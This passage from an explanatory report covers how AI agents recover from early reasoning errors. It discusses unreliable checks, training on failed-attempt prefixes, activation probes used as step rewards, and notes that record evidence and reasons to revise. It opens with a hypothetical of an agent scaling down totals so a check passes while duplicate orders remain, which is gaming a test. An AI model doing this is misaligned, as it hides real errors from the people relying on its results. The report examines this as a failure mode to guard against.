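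A check is unreliable if a wrong solution can pass it. The sales agent could scale down the European totals to match the payment records, and the comparison would succeed even though the duplicate orders remained. Counting distinct order numbers would reveal the real cause, but someone has to think of doing it. Many tasks also have no easy test. Lu and colleagues found the largest gains from review in mathematics and logic, where an answer is often easier to check than to find, as with a completed Sudoku. Gains were smaller for factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

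### Training on runs that contain mistakes

Developers can also train the model itself to recover from an early mistake by having it continue from reasoning that has already gone wrong. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) did this with a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

The method uses problems that the model already solves nearly every time. Reinforcement learning compares several attempts at a problem and strengthens whatever the successful ones did, so the model learns almost nothing when all of them succeed. The researchers found the rare failures on 2,147 such problems and cut each one off at the point from which the model went on to succeed about half the time. They then rewarded the model for reaching the right answer from these partial attempts.

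Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 44.5%. Ordinary training on the same problems reached only 40.7%. To measure recovery, the researchers had each model continue from partial responses of its own:

| Where the model starts | Accuracy before this training | Accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 50.3% | 53.4% |
| The first 30% of a wrong response | 38.3% | 46.9% |
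| The first 30% of a right response | 70.3% | 65.5% |

The trained model lost 6.5 points after a wrong opening, compared with 12.0 without the training, but it also benefited less from a correct one. If these figures held for persisted reasoning, the training would help overall when more than about 36% of inherited openings were wrong. This threshold is rough because the two models continued different responses.

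To find the failures, the researchers had to sample 128 responses to each of 7,500 problems, or 960,000 in total. They tested one small model on mathematics alone, where a program can check every answer. Tsui needed far less data to fine-tune a model on traces that contain corrections, but also used a single small model and measured recovery mainly from planted errors.

Agents are harder to train this way because a single reward at the end of a long run doesn't show which steps helped, so some developers look for a signal to score each step. *PAIR* (Kim, In and colleagues, 2026) tested one option, a probe that reads a model's internal activations and predicts whether the current step is right.

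The probes worked well when the earlier steps were sound but much less well when those steps contained errors. In a test that compared steps continuing an old error with steps repairing it, the probes tended to score the continuations at least as highly as the repairs. A developer who used such a probe as a reward could therefore train an agent to stick to its mistakes. Probes based on attention, meaning how strongly the model draws on each part of its context, scored the repairs higher. *PAIR* combines both signals.

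### Notes that record their evidence

A long-running agent eventually loses its full history, and later steps may then depend on its notes. A bare conclusion gives a later reader no way to judge it. The sales agent could instead write:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Currency conversion inflates the European totals |
| Evidence | The total is 4% too high, and nearly all of the excess is in European orders (step 2) |
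| Confidence | Likely but untested; duplicate orders remain possible |
| Revise if | Totals stay high after the rate change, or an order number appears twice |

The analyst's message the next morning meets the first condition for revising the claim, and the order list at step 40 meets the second. A program could search each new result for repeated order numbers, so the agent wouldn't have to notice them.

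The evidence for such notes is indirect. In Kwon's experiments, marking a false claim "probably" made agents act on it far less often, but marking it "reportedly" made little difference to most models, so the wording of the confidence entry matters. Kwon did not test the other fields. *Memory Is a Derivation* found that stored memories can be incomplete, and a record of the evidence may have the same problem.

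The agent that made the mistake also writes the note, so if it has never thought of duplicate orders, it won't list them as a reason to revise the claim. Longer notes also take up context at every later step, and a summary of them may keep the claim but drop the confidence and evidence. A program can prevent this loss by storing the notes in a file and copying them unchanged into each new context.

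### Which remedy suits which error

| Kind of error | Most suitable remedy | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A chance slip on a question with a definite answer | Several separate attempts and a vote | The attempts share an opening or a bias |
| An approach that has visibly stopped working | A restart with the facts but not the conclusions | Old edits remain in place, or nobody notices the failure |
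| An unsuspected flaw in finished work | Review by a capable model of another family | Both models have the same blind spot |
| A wrong value or diagnosis that a test can expose | An outside check that the program runs | A wrong solution can also pass the test |
| A bad opening that the model tends to follow | Training on its own failed attempts | The model makes less use of good openings |
| A guess that later steps treat as fact | Notes with evidence and reasons to revise | The agent never thought of the real cause |
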